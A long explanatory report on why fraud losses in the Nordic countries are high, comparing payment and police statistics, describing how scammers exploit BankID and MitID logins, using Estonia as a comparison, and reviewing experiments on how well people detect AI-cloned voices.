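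Denmark has the highest trust of any country in the table, yet fraudulent transfers were slightly rarer there than in France, where only about a quarter of people trust strangers. If trust alone made people easy to deceive, Denmark should be near the top. The Dutch had the most fraudulent transfers per person but lost the least per transfer. These counts don't exactly match the number of people defrauded, because one victim may make several transfers and some victims are companies.

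### What the payment figures leave out

The European figures use the same definition of fraud, but they describe what payment firms record. They count fraud in the country where the firm is located, not where the customer lives, so payment companies that serve all of Europe from a small country distort that country's figures. Luxembourg's recorded fraud comes to about €190 per inhabitant, which doesn't mean that its residents lose that much. Fraud against a Swede who uses a foreign payment app may likewise be counted in another country's total. The EBA and ECB also warn of errors in several countries' data, including an overcount of fraudulent transfers in Italy.

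A bigger problem is that banks don't learn about every fraud. In the survey by Houtti and colleagues, an average of 37% of victims across countries had told nobody, and the share was around half in Slovakia and South Korea. People in poorer countries more often wanted to report a scam but didn't know how (a correlation of −0.82 with income). Fraud records therefore probably miss more in Bulgaria than in Norway. Trust could widen this gap, because people who expect the bank and the police to help have more reason to call them. Some of the extra fraud recorded in high-trust countries would then reflect better reporting.

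Payment statistics also leave out cash that changes hands directly. If a Bulgarian pensioner hands an envelope of banknotes to a fake police officer, the bank has no fraudulent transfer to record. The same deception in Sweden would very likely involve a bank transfer, because people there have so little cash. This too makes low-trust countries look safer than they are. Nobody knows how much of the gap between Bulgaria's €0.9 and Sweden's €11.0 these two problems explain, though they are unlikely to explain all of it.

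### Why the national totals disagree

In a joint assessment, Økokrim and its partners in the Nordic police forces counted close to 260,000 reported online frauds in 2023 and estimated that the fraudsters gained €828 million. That is about €29 per inhabitant, nearly twice the €15 that banks and other payment firms in the five countries reported to the European authorities for 2024. The police call their estimate conservative because many victims never come forward. According to a footnote, the Norwegian and Danish figures are estimates by the financial sector, while the Swedish one comes from reports to the police.

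That difference matters because Swedish police estimates are very high. According to *Threat assessment for Sweden's banks* (2026), by the Swedish banking association Finance Sweden, police estimates of what criminals earn from fraud rose from SEK 4.2 billion in 2020 to a peak of 7.5 billion (about €650 million) in 2023, then fell to 6.3 billion in 2024 and 5.7 billion in 2025. If the Nordic assessment used a figure close to the 2023 estimate, Sweden accounts for more than three quarters of the Nordic total with less than two fifths of the population.

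A simple comparison of the newest national figures would be misleading. The table converts them into euros at approximate average exchange rates for 2025.

| Country | Newest national figure | What it counts | Per head | European data for 2024, per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | SEK 5.7 billion, 2025 | Police estimate of criminals' earnings from all fraud | €48 | €14 |
| Finland | €72.5 million, 2025 | Digital fraud, after banks have blocked or recovered payments | €13 | €14 |
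| Norway | NOK 404 million, first half of 2025 | Fraudulent account transfers and card payments | €6 in six months | €19 |
| Denmark | DKK 281 million, 2025 | Five kinds of fraud reported by banks, mostly excluding cards | €6 | €12 |

Swedish and Danish fraud losses differ by about 13% on the common European definition, although the figures in the fourth column suggest that Swedes lose eight times as much as Danes. The Swedish police estimate for 2024 was nearly four times the fraud that Swedish payment firms reported to the European authorities.

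Swedish police figures cover all reported fraud offences, while the financial regulator's figures cover only fraud through the payment firms it supervises, according to the *Payments Report 2025* (2025) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. A fraud in which the victim pays in cash, for instance, could appear in the police figures but not in the regulator's. The regulator's total was a little over SEK 1 billion for the first half of 2024.

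In Finland, by contrast, the banks' figures are usually higher than those of the police, according to Finance Finland, the Finnish financial industry's association. Victims of romance and investment scams in particular may tell their bank but not file a police report. The police also record the amount the victim first reports, even if the bank later recovers some of it. A fixed factor therefore can't convert police figures into bank figures across countries, because it would be above one in one country and below one in another.

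Counts of reported crimes are also hard to compare. Swedish police registered 229,161 fraud offences in 2025, or about 22 per 1,000 people. In Denmark the national cybercrime centre received 28,960 reports, or about five per 1,000, according to *Årsrapport om it-relateret økonomisk kriminalitet 2025*, the annual report of NSK, the police unit that runs the centre. The Swedish figure covers every kind of fraud. The Danish one covers only IT-related financial crime and leaves out cases that local police districts registered themselves, but it includes reports from people who received a scam message and did not act on it. NSK believes many more cases go unreported.

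The Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimated that scams cost Kenya, Vietnam, Thailand and Brazil more than 3% of their GDP in 2023. The €828 million in the Nordic assessment is roughly 0.05% of the region's GDP. Houtti and colleagues point out that the alliance's survey didn't use representative samples, but it would take a very large error for the Nordic countries to have lost more relative to income.

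### How the four countries' losses have moved

Norway has the clearest series of fraud losses measured the same way every year, which is more reliable than a comparison between two different methods. Finanstilsynet's *Svindelstatistikk første halvår 2024* (2024), from the Norwegian financial regulator, covers transfers and card payments, whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. Losses rose from NOK 241 million in the first half of 2022 to NOK 607 million in the first half of 2024. Of the 2024 losses, NOK 360 million came from payments that criminals had manipulated customers into making. The regulator thinks the true figure for that amount is higher, because customers bear most of these losses themselves and some probably never tell the bank.

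Norway's fraud losses were NOK 929 million in 2023, according to Finanstilsynet's *Svindelstatistikk andre halvår 2023* (2024). The regulator's total for 2024 was NOK 1.227 billion, according to a news agency story reproduced in Washinmura's *Norway Blocks 8.4 Million Scams in a Single Quarter* (2026). That is about €106 million, almost exactly Norway's total in the European data. Losses in the first half of 2025 were NOK 404 million, according to regulator figures in Ground News' *Fewer people were scammed in the first half of last year* (2026). That is a third less than a year earlier. *Norwegian Banks' Fight Against Fraud* (2026), from the banks' association Finans Norge, also reports that losses fell while attempts kept rising.

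None of these Norwegian totals is complete. Finans Norge (2025) points out that the regulator's statistics leave out some losses that banks aren't legally required to compensate.

Finland's losses are still rising. According to Finance Finland, criminals got away with €72.5 million in 2025, up 15% from €62.9 million in 2024. They tried to steal €148 million, up 38% from €107.2 million, but the share they kept fell from 59% to 49%. These figures count only attempts in which a payment had begun or was about to begin. They exclude calls that people hung up on, so the success rate per call is far lower than 49%.

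Danish losses also rose in 2025 in the two largest categories. Danes lost DKK 124.9 million to investment fraud and DKK 91.1 million to online banking fraud, which includes fake bank employees persuading customers to transfer money or hand over their login. Fake invoices cost companies another DKK 37.5 million, romance fraud cost DKK 15.6 million, and criminals posing as company executives took DKK 11.4 million. These figures come from the banks' association and appear in *Fraud in Denmark* (2026) by Finansforbundet, the Danish finance workers' union.

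These add up to the DKK 281 million in the table. The total leaves out most card fraud. It also leaves out doorstep scams, in which a fake bank employee collects the victim's card in person. Doorstep scams cost about DKK 15 million in the first half of the year.

The number of fraud cases can be a misleading measure of losses. Danish banks recorded 9,127 cases of online banking fraud in 2023 and 4,863 in 2025, a drop of almost half. But the average loss per case rose from about DKK 11,500 to about DKK 18,700, so total losses fell by only 13%.

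In Sweden, payment firms' figures show the same trend as the police estimates. The *Consumer Protection Report 2026* (2026) from Finansinspektionen, the Swedish regulator, concludes that the total amount lost has fallen since 2024, although the number of attempts remains high. By contrast, fraudulent payments in the Netherlands, also a high-trust country, rose by 22% to €198 million in 2025, or €11 per head, according to *More fraud in payments in 2025* from DNB, the Dutch central bank.

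### What else trusting countries have in common

The Nordic police list several weaknesses that don't necessarily depend on how much people trust strangers. The most obvious is wealth, which probably explains much of the difference in average losses, since someone with larger savings can lose more in a single call. But wealth can't easily explain everything. Norway's GDP per head is about five times Bulgaria's, while its recorded transfer fraud per head is 14 times as high. In the survey by Houtti and colleagues, people in richer countries lost money less often. Wealth seems to raise the amount lost per victim but reduce the number of victims.

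Easy credit means a victim can lose more than they own. Økokrim and its partners list easy access to large loans as one reason fraudsters find Nordic residents attractive. Finans Norge reports that some victims of investment and romance fraud borrow to send more money. In Denmark, reported cases of credit fraud fell from 2,186 in 2021 to 1,052 in 2025. Most of the 2025 cases involved loans or subscriptions that criminals had taken out in someone else's name. NSK thinks the recent fall is probably due to lenders adding checks, such as a second step to confirm the borrower's identity. If so, Denmark reduced this kind of fraud without its citizens having to become less trusting.

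Instant payments give banks less time to stop a transfer or recover the money, and Økokrim and its partners count them among the weaknesses that criminals exploit. The European data offer a partial test, although they don't include Sweden and Denmark. Between the first half of 2022 and the second half of 2024, the number of instant transfers in euros rose by 98%, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%.

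However, the value of fraudulent instant transfers grew by 59%, while the value of all instant transfers grew by 74%. In the second half of 2024, the average fraudulent instant transfer was worth about €1,330, compared with about €3,010 for an ordinary one. Faster payments seem to go with more frequent but smaller frauds, which is roughly the Dutch pattern and nearly the reverse of the Danish one. Most banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers since October 2025, so differences in payment speed between countries should shrink. If speed is an important cause of Nordic losses, losses elsewhere should move towards the Nordic level over the next few years.

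Sweden uses little cash, so criminals have fewer chances to steal it. Finance Sweden reports that the country had no bank robberies, cash-in-transit robberies or attacks on the main network's cash machines in 2025. A criminal who wants money from a Swedish account must usually get past the customer's login, and deceiving the customer is often the easiest way to do it. Some of Sweden's fraud may therefore have replaced other kinds of theft. A country with less fraud but more robberies will look safer in a table of fraud losses, even if it isn't safer overall.

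Open registers help criminals choose whom to call and what to say. Finance Sweden describes how fraudsters use online search services to find a person's identity number, address and income and build a believable story around them. A caller who knows these details sounds like someone with access to the bank's files. Sweden, Norway and Finland open individual tax records to the public. Denmark doesn't, and it has fewer fraudulent transfers per head than the other three. This fits the idea that open registers help fraudsters, but Denmark could differ for many other reasons, such as the design of its login system.

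Company registration is a similar weakness. Anyone can register a company quickly and easily in the Nordic countries, and criminals use companies to appear legitimate and to launder what they steal. According to Økokrim and its partners, the authorities usually check the details of a new company but rarely notice suspicious changes to an existing one. Since April 2024, the Swedish companies register has had to verify that its information is correct. Finans Norge describes criminals getting loans with falsified incomes and manipulated business registrations. This fraud deceives a lender's computer system, so it doesn't depend on one person trusting another.

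### Which of these are effects of trust?

Some of these features may exist because the society is trusting, which would make them more than rival explanations for fraud. Økokrim and its partners describe open registers and lightly checked benefit systems under the heading "trust rather than control". If a state publishes people's incomes and accepts what companies tell it because it expects honesty, trust leads to fraud through these practices. A statistical study that held them constant would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure.

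Instant payments are different because countries can adopt them regardless of how much their citizens trust each other, and Europe is now doing so by law. Wealth is harder to classify because some economists believe that trust helps countries become rich. If they are right, some of the extra loss per victim is also an indirect effect of trust.

Neither the survey by Houtti and colleagues nor the Danish transfer figures give much support to the idea that people in high-trust societies are easier to fool. These societies may still be more exposed because their institutions require fewer checks, make more data public and move more money at once. The evidence for this is mostly the judgement of police and banks, who see how the crimes work but haven't measured how much each weakness contributes.

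The honesty of trusting societies offers only partial protection, because fraud takes only a small number of callers and some of them can be abroad. Økokrim and its partners report that bank scammers are often young men with Nordic citizenship who work across borders within the region, while international groups tend to run investment and romance fraud. In Norway, about 54% of the money lost through fraudulent transfers in the first half of 2024 went directly to accounts abroad.

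Changes over time are perhaps the best reason to doubt that generalised trust is the main driver of fraud losses. The Swedish police estimate of fraud earnings rose by almost 80% between 2020 and 2023, then fell by about a quarter in two years. Norwegian losses more than doubled between early 2022 and early 2024, then fell by a third. Trust changes much more slowly, and in Pew's surveys the share of Swedes who trust others rose between 2020 and 2025. Trust may affect the average level of losses, but something that changes much faster must cause these swings.

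## How do scams that use BankID and similar logins work?

A criminal who wants money from a Nordic bank account usually has to get past the owner's electronic identity (eID). Criminals usually persuade the owner to use the eID for them or get a copy of it onto their own phone, and they seldom break the technology itself. Banks and eID companies have blocked several of these methods in recent years and criminals have moved to others, which may help explain why losses rise and fall so much faster than trust does.

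### What an eID does and how often people use it

People use an eID both to log in and to sign. A login lets a criminal look around an account, while a signature can move money or create a debt. Swedish banks developed BankID and issue it to their customers. Norwegian banks have issued a separate eID, also called BankID, since 2004, and Stø, a company they own, runs it. Stø's *Regulatoriske avklaringer for datadeling i BankID Antisvindel 2.0* (2026) describes the company's plan to become the only issuer during 2026, under a model that no longer depends on the banks. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government is responsible for MitID.

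The table combines figures from Swedish BankID, Stø, the Agency for Digital Government's *Numbers and Statistics* and Biometric Update's *NFC based IDV with liveness delivers zero fraud*. The number of Norwegian uses comes from Biometric Update.

| | Swedish BankID | Norwegian BankID | MitID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8.6 million | 4.6 million | 5.5 million |
| Uses per year | 7.6 billion (2024) | 901 million (2025) | 1.07 billion (2024) |
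| Uses per user per year | about 880 | about 195 | about 195 |

The average Swedish user approves something in BankID more than twice a day, about four and a half times as often as a Norwegian or a Dane. There is only weak evidence that approving so often makes people careless. In 2024, Swedish payment firms recorded only slightly more fraudulent transfers per head than Norwegian ones. Danish firms recorded little more than half as many as Norwegian firms, although Danes and Norwegians use their eIDs equally often. According to Swedish BankID, it was used 5.1 billion times in 2020 and 7.1 billion times in 2023. Police estimates of fraud earnings also rose over those years, but they fell in 2024 while BankID use kept growing.

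An eID matters more for the size of each loss. Norwegians can use BankID for about 12,000 public and 4,000 private services. Stø quotes a University of Oslo research project that called Norway's handling of digital identities "a success and a catastrophe at the same time". The researchers point out that a criminal with someone else's eID can transfer money, apply for loans, set up companies, collect benefits and change public registers. A thief with a stolen bank card can do only a little of this.

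### The main methods

In the simplest scam, a caller posing as the bank or the police asks for the victim's codes, or starts a login at the victim's bank and asks the victim to approve it. In the second version, the request on the victim's phone is genuine, which makes the caller's story more believable. In 2024, 89% of Danish users said they felt secure using MitID. That confidence is mostly reasonable, but it can lead users to trust a caller who seems able to make the app respond.

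Norwegian BankID warns the public that no reputable organisation asks for login details by phone, text or email. It says phishing "largely relies on the trust consumers have in credible entities" such as banks and the police, which is trust in institutions rather than in strangers.

According to Finance Sweden, the most common method in Sweden now combines a text message with a call. The text appears to come from a company and includes a customer service number. When the victim calls, the person who answers either runs the scam or offers to "connect" the victim to their bank. No outside company can connect anyone to a bank's security department, but few customers have a reason to know that. The usual advice to distrust unexpected callers doesn't help, because the victim made the call.

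Callers often want information that will let them into an account. In June 2026 a court in Nykøbing Falster, Denmark, convicted four men of defrauding 1,133 people this way. The case had the most victims of any Danish fraud case, according to B.T.'s *Fire dømt for omfattende kontaktbedragerier* (2026). The group reached people by text, email and phone, usually in combination. One man received seven years in prison and the others five, and all four have appealed. Police had shelved several hundred of the cases when a lead from a small investigation, which ran through a German bank, connected them in 2023. A fraud against one person often looks hopeless to investigate, so criminals take little risk with each victim.

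Other criminals use a fake website that passes whatever the victim types to the real one. *Svindelnetværk har fundet metode til at omgå MitID's sikkerhed* (Hansen, 2026) reports that a Danish network adapted this to MitID, which asks people to scan a QR code with their phone when they log in. Victims received an email that seemed to come from a service such as their official digital mailbox, scanned a code and unknowingly let the criminals into their online bank. Police have charged nine people with taking about DKK 10 million from at least 300 Danes. All nine deny it. Nobody has broken MitID's encryption, and the Agency for Digital Government calls this an advanced phishing attack, not a hole in MitID.

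Police believe the network tried to defraud about 6,000 people. If so, about one attempt in 20 succeeded, with an average loss of about DKK 33,000. Estimates of success rates are rare, and this one is rough because police may not know of every email the network sent or of every victim.

Remote-access software gives the criminal control of the victim's screen and keyboard. Support technicians use the same programs, so a bank can't simply treat them as malicious. Finance Sweden describes how a fraudster gets the customer to install such a program, sets up a payment in the customer's online bank and then tricks the customer into signing it. The bank sees a payment from the customer's own device with the customer's own signature. Banks are trying to recognise these sessions by how the person moves around the app or website.

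### Borrowed phones and home visits

Criminals can also get a new BankID issued in the victim's name without the victim's cooperation. Finance Sweden reports that this kind of theft became more common in 2025. Fraudsters, who rarely work alone, borrow phones from taxi drivers, approach young people in bars and restaurants, answer advertisements on second-hand sites and go door to door. By the time they have the phone, they know the victim's security code, and they use both to create a second BankID on their own phone. They may then wait a long time before using it, so that the bank doesn't connect the new BankID with the theft. Some victims don't realise what happened and can't describe it. Finance Sweden suspects that some other supposed victims took part in the fraud.

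A Swedish court convicted two people of fraud in a case of this kind in August 2026. Gräsberg (2026), in *Lånade ut mobilen på restaurang*, reports that two men borrowed people's phones in a restaurant, created new BankIDs on their own phones, and used them to transfer money and rent a car. Police caught the men after stopping the rental car, which was in someone else's name. This is probably the clearest case in this section of trust in strangers leading to a loss. It also shows how much someone can do with a single eID, since the same credential that gave access to a bank account was enough to rent a car.

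Home visits by fraudsters have increased significantly since late 2024. The visitor claims to represent a company or a public authority and offers to help with an invented problem, in order to steal valuables or get access to the victim's bank card and eID. Finance Sweden expects more of these visits as banks block other methods. A gang can make far fewer visits than calls, and visitors are more likely to be arrested, so there should be fewer attempts than by phone, but victims face having a criminal in their home as well as losing money.

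### The Copenhagen case

On 2 September 2026, Copenhagen Police arrested a 24-year-old Swedish citizen on suspicion of taking DKK 1.2 million from 11 people in Denmark. Police say he called and texted people while posing as their bank, and manipulated them into transferring money and approving payments in MitID (B.T., *Ung svensker sigtes for bedragerier for 1,2 millioner*, 2026). The next day a judge ordered 27 days in custody. According to B.T.'s *Svensker fængslet for kontaktbedrageri for 1,2 millioner kroner* (2026), he allegedly told victims they had been the target of fraud or something similar, and the money went to a third party.

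These are preliminary charges, which in Denmark come before any indictment. The hearing was closed, so the public doesn't know what evidence the police have or whether the man admits anything. Danish newspapers don't appear to have reported an outcome by early December 2026.

If the charge is right, each step worked because it relied on something real. The victims have a bank, banks contact customers about suspicious payments, and fraud is common enough to make a warning believable. The MitID request was real and appeared on the victim's own phone. The only false part was the caller's identity, which the app couldn't check. MitID worked as designed, confirming that the right person was approving a payment on the right device.

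The average alleged loss was about DKK 109,000 (€14,600), nearly six times the average for online banking fraud in Denmark in 2025. A victim who approves the payments can lose far more than one whose card details are stolen. Because the customers approved the transfers, these would count as authorised payments, which affects who bears the loss.

*24-årig svensker anholdt for omfattende bedrageri i Danmark* (Elmelund, 2026) reproduces the advice Copenhagen Police published after the arrest. The police advise people to hang up and ring the bank's main number themselves, and never to transfer money or approve "refunds", because the bank can move or freeze their money without their help. They also suggest hiding one's address and phone number in public directories, where police have seen fraudsters look for targets.

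The caller in another Copenhagen case used such information. In July 2026 the city court sentenced the 21-year-old to two years and eight months in prison for frauds worth nearly DKK 6 million, according to B.T.'s *Bedragerier over telefonen foregik fra Thailand, Dubai og Tyrkiet* (2026). Over 18 months the caller rang Danes from Thailand, Dubai and Turkey, often posing as an employee of the national police's IT department. For part of that time, the caller targeted people with first names that suggest an older person, such as Jytte, Tove and Ruth. The caller persuaded victims, including a sports club, a waterworks and a congregation, to hand over cards or transfer large sums.

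The caller regarded this as a job, and one employer paid DKK 80,000 to 90,000 a month. The frauds brought in about DKK 330,000 a month on average, so that salary would have taken about a quarter of the proceeds. Fluent Danish speakers willing to do this work are evidently expensive, which limits how many calls a gang can afford.

### Codes, apps, QR codes and passkeys

The oldest design still in use is the one-time code. A small device or a text message supplies a number, which the user types into a website along with a password. The number doesn't show what it will approve, and it also works if someone else types it within the time limit. In 2012 Kristian Gjøsteen, a cryptographer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, published a video showing how easily a thief could steal these login details, according to The Nordic Page's *NTNU Researcher Warns against Security of Bank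 ID Password* (2012). Ctrl blog's undated post *Norway’s BankID undermines anti-phishing best practices* objects that Norwegian BankID's login window appears inside the pages of ordinary shops, so customers get used to typing a bank password into unfamiliar sites. The post may describe an older version of BankID.

An app can show what the user is about to approve, such as a login to a named bank or a payment of a certain amount. Norwegian BankID has moved most users from code devices to its app, which more than 3.7 million of its 4.6 million users have downloaded. The app removes the code that a fraudster could ask for, but a victim can still approve a request that the fraudster started. The details on the screen help only if people read them, and a frightened person may not do so while a caller is explaining what to press.

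Swedish BankID and MitID both use QR codes tied to the login session, which help prevent users from approving logins that someone else started. The website shows the code and the user has to scan it, so the phone and the screen must normally be in the same place. If a caller in another city starts a login, the code appears on the caller's screen and the victim has nothing to scan. Scammers can get round this by showing victims a copy of the code on a fake site, as the Danish network described by Hansen did.

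Passkeys prevent fake sites from passing on a user's login. A passkey is a secret key stored on the user's device that works only with the web address it was created for. A fake site has a different address, so it receives nothing it can use, however genuine it looks. The passkey identifies the device rather than the person holding it, so Norwegian BankID combines it with a face scan to check that the right living person is present. According to Norwegian BankID, over 1.5 million users, or about a third, have activated biometric login.

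A higher official rating doesn't mean that a login method is harder to phish, because the ratings cover much besides phishing. Norwegian BankID with a password meets the EU's highest assurance level, High, while the biometric version, which uses passkeys, meets the level below, Substantial. A bank or authority that insists on the highest level may therefore require the method that is easier to phish.

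Another approach is to warn the user during the scam. Stø's new anti-fraud system analyses each BankID transaction as it happens, whereas the previous one did so afterwards. It can stop a transaction, block the BankID and show a message in the app about what the user is approving or why something was cancelled. The message reaches the victim during the call through a channel the caller doesn't control, but a caller who expects a warning can explain it away in advance. Finance Sweden reports that investment fraudsters already give victims scripted answers to the bank's questions.

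The existing system sends banks between 40,000 and 60,000 alarms a year, depending on which of Stø's two figures from 2026 is right. That is at most one alarm for every 15,000 uses. Norwegian law lets banks and payment firms share customer data to prevent fraud. Stø is neither, but after discussions with the financial and data protection regulators, it concluded that it could receive the data as a contractor to the banks.

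### Which BankID is safer?

Snorre Garmann, technology director at the Norwegian company Enso, compared the Norwegian and Swedish BankIDs and concluded that Norway should learn from Sweden, whose system he considers more resistant to phishing (Mehammer, *Mener svensk BankID er sikrere enn vår*, 1 September 2026). Øyvind Westby Brekke, the head of Stø, replied three days later in Digi.no's *BankID* (2026).

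Brekke argued that such comparisons have little value, because an outsider doesn't know the architecture in detail and the two systems have different strengths. Stø is aiming for no phishing of BankID, and Brekke cited the Norwegian bank DNB, which reports stopping 96% of attempts. Sparebanken Norge, another bank, reports almost no losses from identity theft since it began acting on BankID's alarms. Stø is also testing QR codes, but won't introduce them if too many users find them difficult. Gjøsteen, the critic from 2012, now recommends passkeys. Brekke replied that Norwegian BankID already uses them for biometric login and may extend their use, but that the technology is still new to many people.

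Garmann seems to have the better case on the narrow question. Norway is still testing a protection that Sweden already has, and secrecy is a weak defence of an architecture. The figures Brekke quotes show that banks catch most phishing after it begins, not that BankID prevents it. They also come from only two banks, and Brekke acknowledges that other banks have not yet connected the alarms to automatic blocking.

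Brekke's point about how much phishing matters is stronger. As phishing becomes harder, criminals turn to fake investments, romance fraud and the "safe account" call, in which the victim makes the transfer. The Norwegian insurer Frende recently warned that fraudsters now avoid asking for BankID and manipulate people in other ways. Neither QR codes nor passkeys would have prevented the alleged Copenhagen frauds, in which customers used their own MitID to approve payments. This may be why Sweden's apparently better login has no visible effect on the national totals for 2024, but those totals don't separate phishing from other fraud, so they can't settle the dispute.

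Usability is also a legitimate concern. Marte Eidsand Kjørven, a law professor at the University of Oslo, considers it a human rights problem that people without an eID, particularly BankID, can't access the same basic services as others. A login that stopped all fraud but that a tenth of pensioners couldn't use would be a poor national identity system.

### Stricter issuing

The best evidence that design can end a type of fraud comes from changes to how Swedish banks issue BankID. A fraudster who obtained a new Mobile BankID in someone else's name could use it without further help from the victim, so the banks made issuing stricter as part of a wider programme they presented to the government in May 2024. Finance Sweden reports that this has virtually eliminated unauthorised transactions connected with the issuing of Mobile BankID. The programme also included payment limits and delays, but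 those limit the loss after a deception has succeeded.

Thieves still obtain new BankIDs by borrowing victims' phones. The most likely explanation is that the banks have closed the remote route, so the remaining thieves have to stand next to the victim. Finance Sweden also connects the rise in physical theft with stronger digital security. A gang abroad can't borrow a taxi driver's phone, and even a local gang can approach only a few people in an evening. Stricter issuing has therefore probably reduced the number of attempts much more than the share that succeed.

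Since March 2026, Norway's BankID has required app users who never scanned a passport or national identity card to scan one, along with their face (*ID verification*, 2026). Users whose scan fails can keep using the app as before until they receive a new request. This avoids locking people out, but someone using another person's BankID might also keep access for a while.

### State eIDs and the EU wallet

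Sweden plans to launch a state eID, Sverige-id, on 1 December 2026. Biometric Update's *Sweden to launch government eID in December 2026* reports that it will be open to citizens and foreign residents, work for signatures and for access to other EU countries' services, and meet the EU's highest trust level. The main motive is to reduce dependence on BankID, rather than to prevent fraud. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* calls a state eID that works for payments an important complement, because so many people rely on one commercial operator. The Riksbank had earlier pointed out that people without a bank account can't get a BankID, and that the country needs an alternative if BankID fails in a crisis.

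Sverige-id, the new state eID, will probably do little to stop scam callers, who can ask a victim to approve a request in either app. Finance Sweden expects criminals to misuse it, and wants the police and banks to exchange information about how people use it so that they can spot remote control and exploited identities. Scams may increase for a time, since criminals often use news as bait and a new eID gives them a plausible reason to call. In the longer run, a state eID would let a bank block a compromised BankID without cutting the customer off from other services. Finance Sweden reports that customers whose BankID is blocked sometimes threaten bank staff, because so much of daily life depends on it.

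The EU is extending a similar system to all its members. The European Identity Wallet is meant to serve as an eID, store certificates and provide electronic signatures, and the Riksbank gives November 2026 as the deadline for member states to introduce it. If a universal eID is part of what attracts fraudsters to the Nordic countries, countries such as Italy and Bulgaria will acquire the same weakness without becoming more trusting. Their fraud figures over the next few years will be a useful test of this explanation.

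### Estonia has the login without the trust

Estonia already offers an imperfect version of that test. Estonians use eIDs much as Nordic residents do, but in recent rounds of the values surveys, between a third and two-fifths of them said that most people can be trusted, well below the Nordic level. Smart-ID, the most popular app, requires one PIN to log in and another to sign or pay. If these scams depended on Nordic levels of trust, they should work poorly in Estonia.

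These scams work well in Estonia. *Estonian Cyber Fraud and Social Engineering Evolution Analysis (2016-2026)*, an unofficial compilation of figures and reports, describes callers who start a login or payment at the victim's bank and talk the victim into approving it in Smart-ID. By 2025 some were posing as the health insurance fund or the national electricity network and promising a refund. Payments require a separate PIN, which should make people pause, but a victim who expects a refund has a reason to enter it.

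The compilation gives Estonian losses of €29 million in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, and cites the state's Information System Authority for losses of €5–10 million a year in the 2010s. Estonia has 1.36 million inhabitants, so the 2025 loss is about €21 per head, compared with €13 in Finland and €6 in Denmark in the newest national figures. Estonians are also poorer than Finns or Danes. The comparison is only rough, because the Estonian total is second-hand and the compilation doesn't define it, but even half that loss would be a serious problem for Estonia.

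Differences within Estonia point the same way. Russian speakers make up 25–28% of the population but accounted for over 30% of fraud cases at the bank SEB in the first half of 2024. Estonian-speaking customers bore slightly less than half of the losses. The compilation says the Russian-speaking minority is more distrustful of the state, and that criminals exploit this distrust by threatening invented legal action. If so, distrust did not protect them. But language may be the simpler explanation, because most fraudulent callers spoke Russian and would have phoned people who understood them.

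Estonia's experience suggests that an approval on a phone and a believable caller are enough for these scams, even without Nordic levels of trust. But the eID can't explain why losses tripled when they did, because Estonians had already used Smart-ID for eight years. Neither the login nor the public's trust is likely to have changed that much in a year. An increase in convincing calls and messages is a more plausible explanation, and the compilation attributes much of that increase to criminals who had learned to operate in fluent Estonian.

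Arnis Paršovs, a security researcher at the University of Tartu quoted in the compilation, puts more of the responsibility on the banks. Over six years, Estonians lost millions to Smart-ID phishing and often took the blame for carelessness, while the banks were slow to use the protective measures available to them.

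## How well do AI-made voices and messages deceive people?

In experiments, most listeners accept an AI copy of a person's voice as the original, and emails that AI tailors to their recipients get more clicks than ordinary phishing. Both should make fraud succeed more often, and both are cheap enough that the number of attempts should rise too. It is harder to say how much they add to losses, because researchers recorded clicks, made-up passwords, harmless app downloads or opinions about whether a voice was human, and no participant lost money.

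### How voice cloning works

Text-to-speech software reads text aloud in a synthetic voice, and voice cloning makes that voice sound like a particular person's. Voice conversion keeps the words of a recording but changes who seems to be speaking, as *When voices can be cloned* explains. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes cloning in two steps. One neural network, the encoder, turns a recording of the target into a numerical description of what makes their voice distinctive. Another, the decoder, uses that description to read new text in the target's voice.

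Voice-cloning software has already learned how speech works from many other speakers, so it needs little audio of the target. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) gives a range of a few seconds to a few minutes. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds were enough for an 85% match with the original speaker. That figure measures similarity, not the share of relatives who would believe the clone. A short video on social media would usually contain enough speech to clone a voice.

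### Can listeners tell a clone from the real person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans using only each speaker's answers to two prompts and a commercial ElevenLabs service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 people, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, the typical listener said yes 83% of the time. Listeners typically said yes 100% of the time for two real clips of the same person and 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices.

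Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could give the voice their full attention, so someone worrying about their savings would probably do worse. But a parent might notice more, because they know their child's voice far better than these listeners knew a stranger's.

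A later British study found clones even harder to recognise. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 40 real voices, a clone of each made from about four minutes of audio, and 40 generic AI voices that copied no specific person. Each experiment had 50 listeners. The table shows how often they judged a voice to be human.

| Voices in the experiment | Real voices | Clones | Generic AI voices |
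|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic AI | 81% | not included | 41% |
| Real and clones | 62% | 58% | not included |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could barely tell the clones from real people, but they often recognised the generic voices as artificial. The convincing clones also made listeners doubt real speakers. They accepted the same 40 human recordings as real 62% of the time in the experiment with clones, compared with 81% in the other experiment. If clones become common, people may start to doubt genuine calls.

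Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every recording, which probably made the task harder. In the American study, all 300 listeners correctly judged the same six recordings, which were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and several "ums". But background noise was not a reliable sign overall that a recording was real, and a criminal can easily add it.

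*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on 16 clips of scam-call openings, such as a bank warning or a lottery win. Half the clips were AI-generated, and listeners classified only 37.5% correctly. They relied on pauses, filler words, rhythm and emotion, all of which the AI clips contained, and they were often confident when they were wrong. The AI voices were generic, a type the British listeners had often recognised. But the human clips came from two people reading scripts with the "ums" already written in, and most listeners labelled five of those eight clips as AI, so stilted acting may explain part of the poor result.

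Listeners did better in an experiment from a few years ago, cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers classified 73% of recordings correctly. But Barrington and colleagues note that such studies used weaker cloning tools than the best commercial ones. Training listeners may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech, but they still couldn't tell it from human speech.

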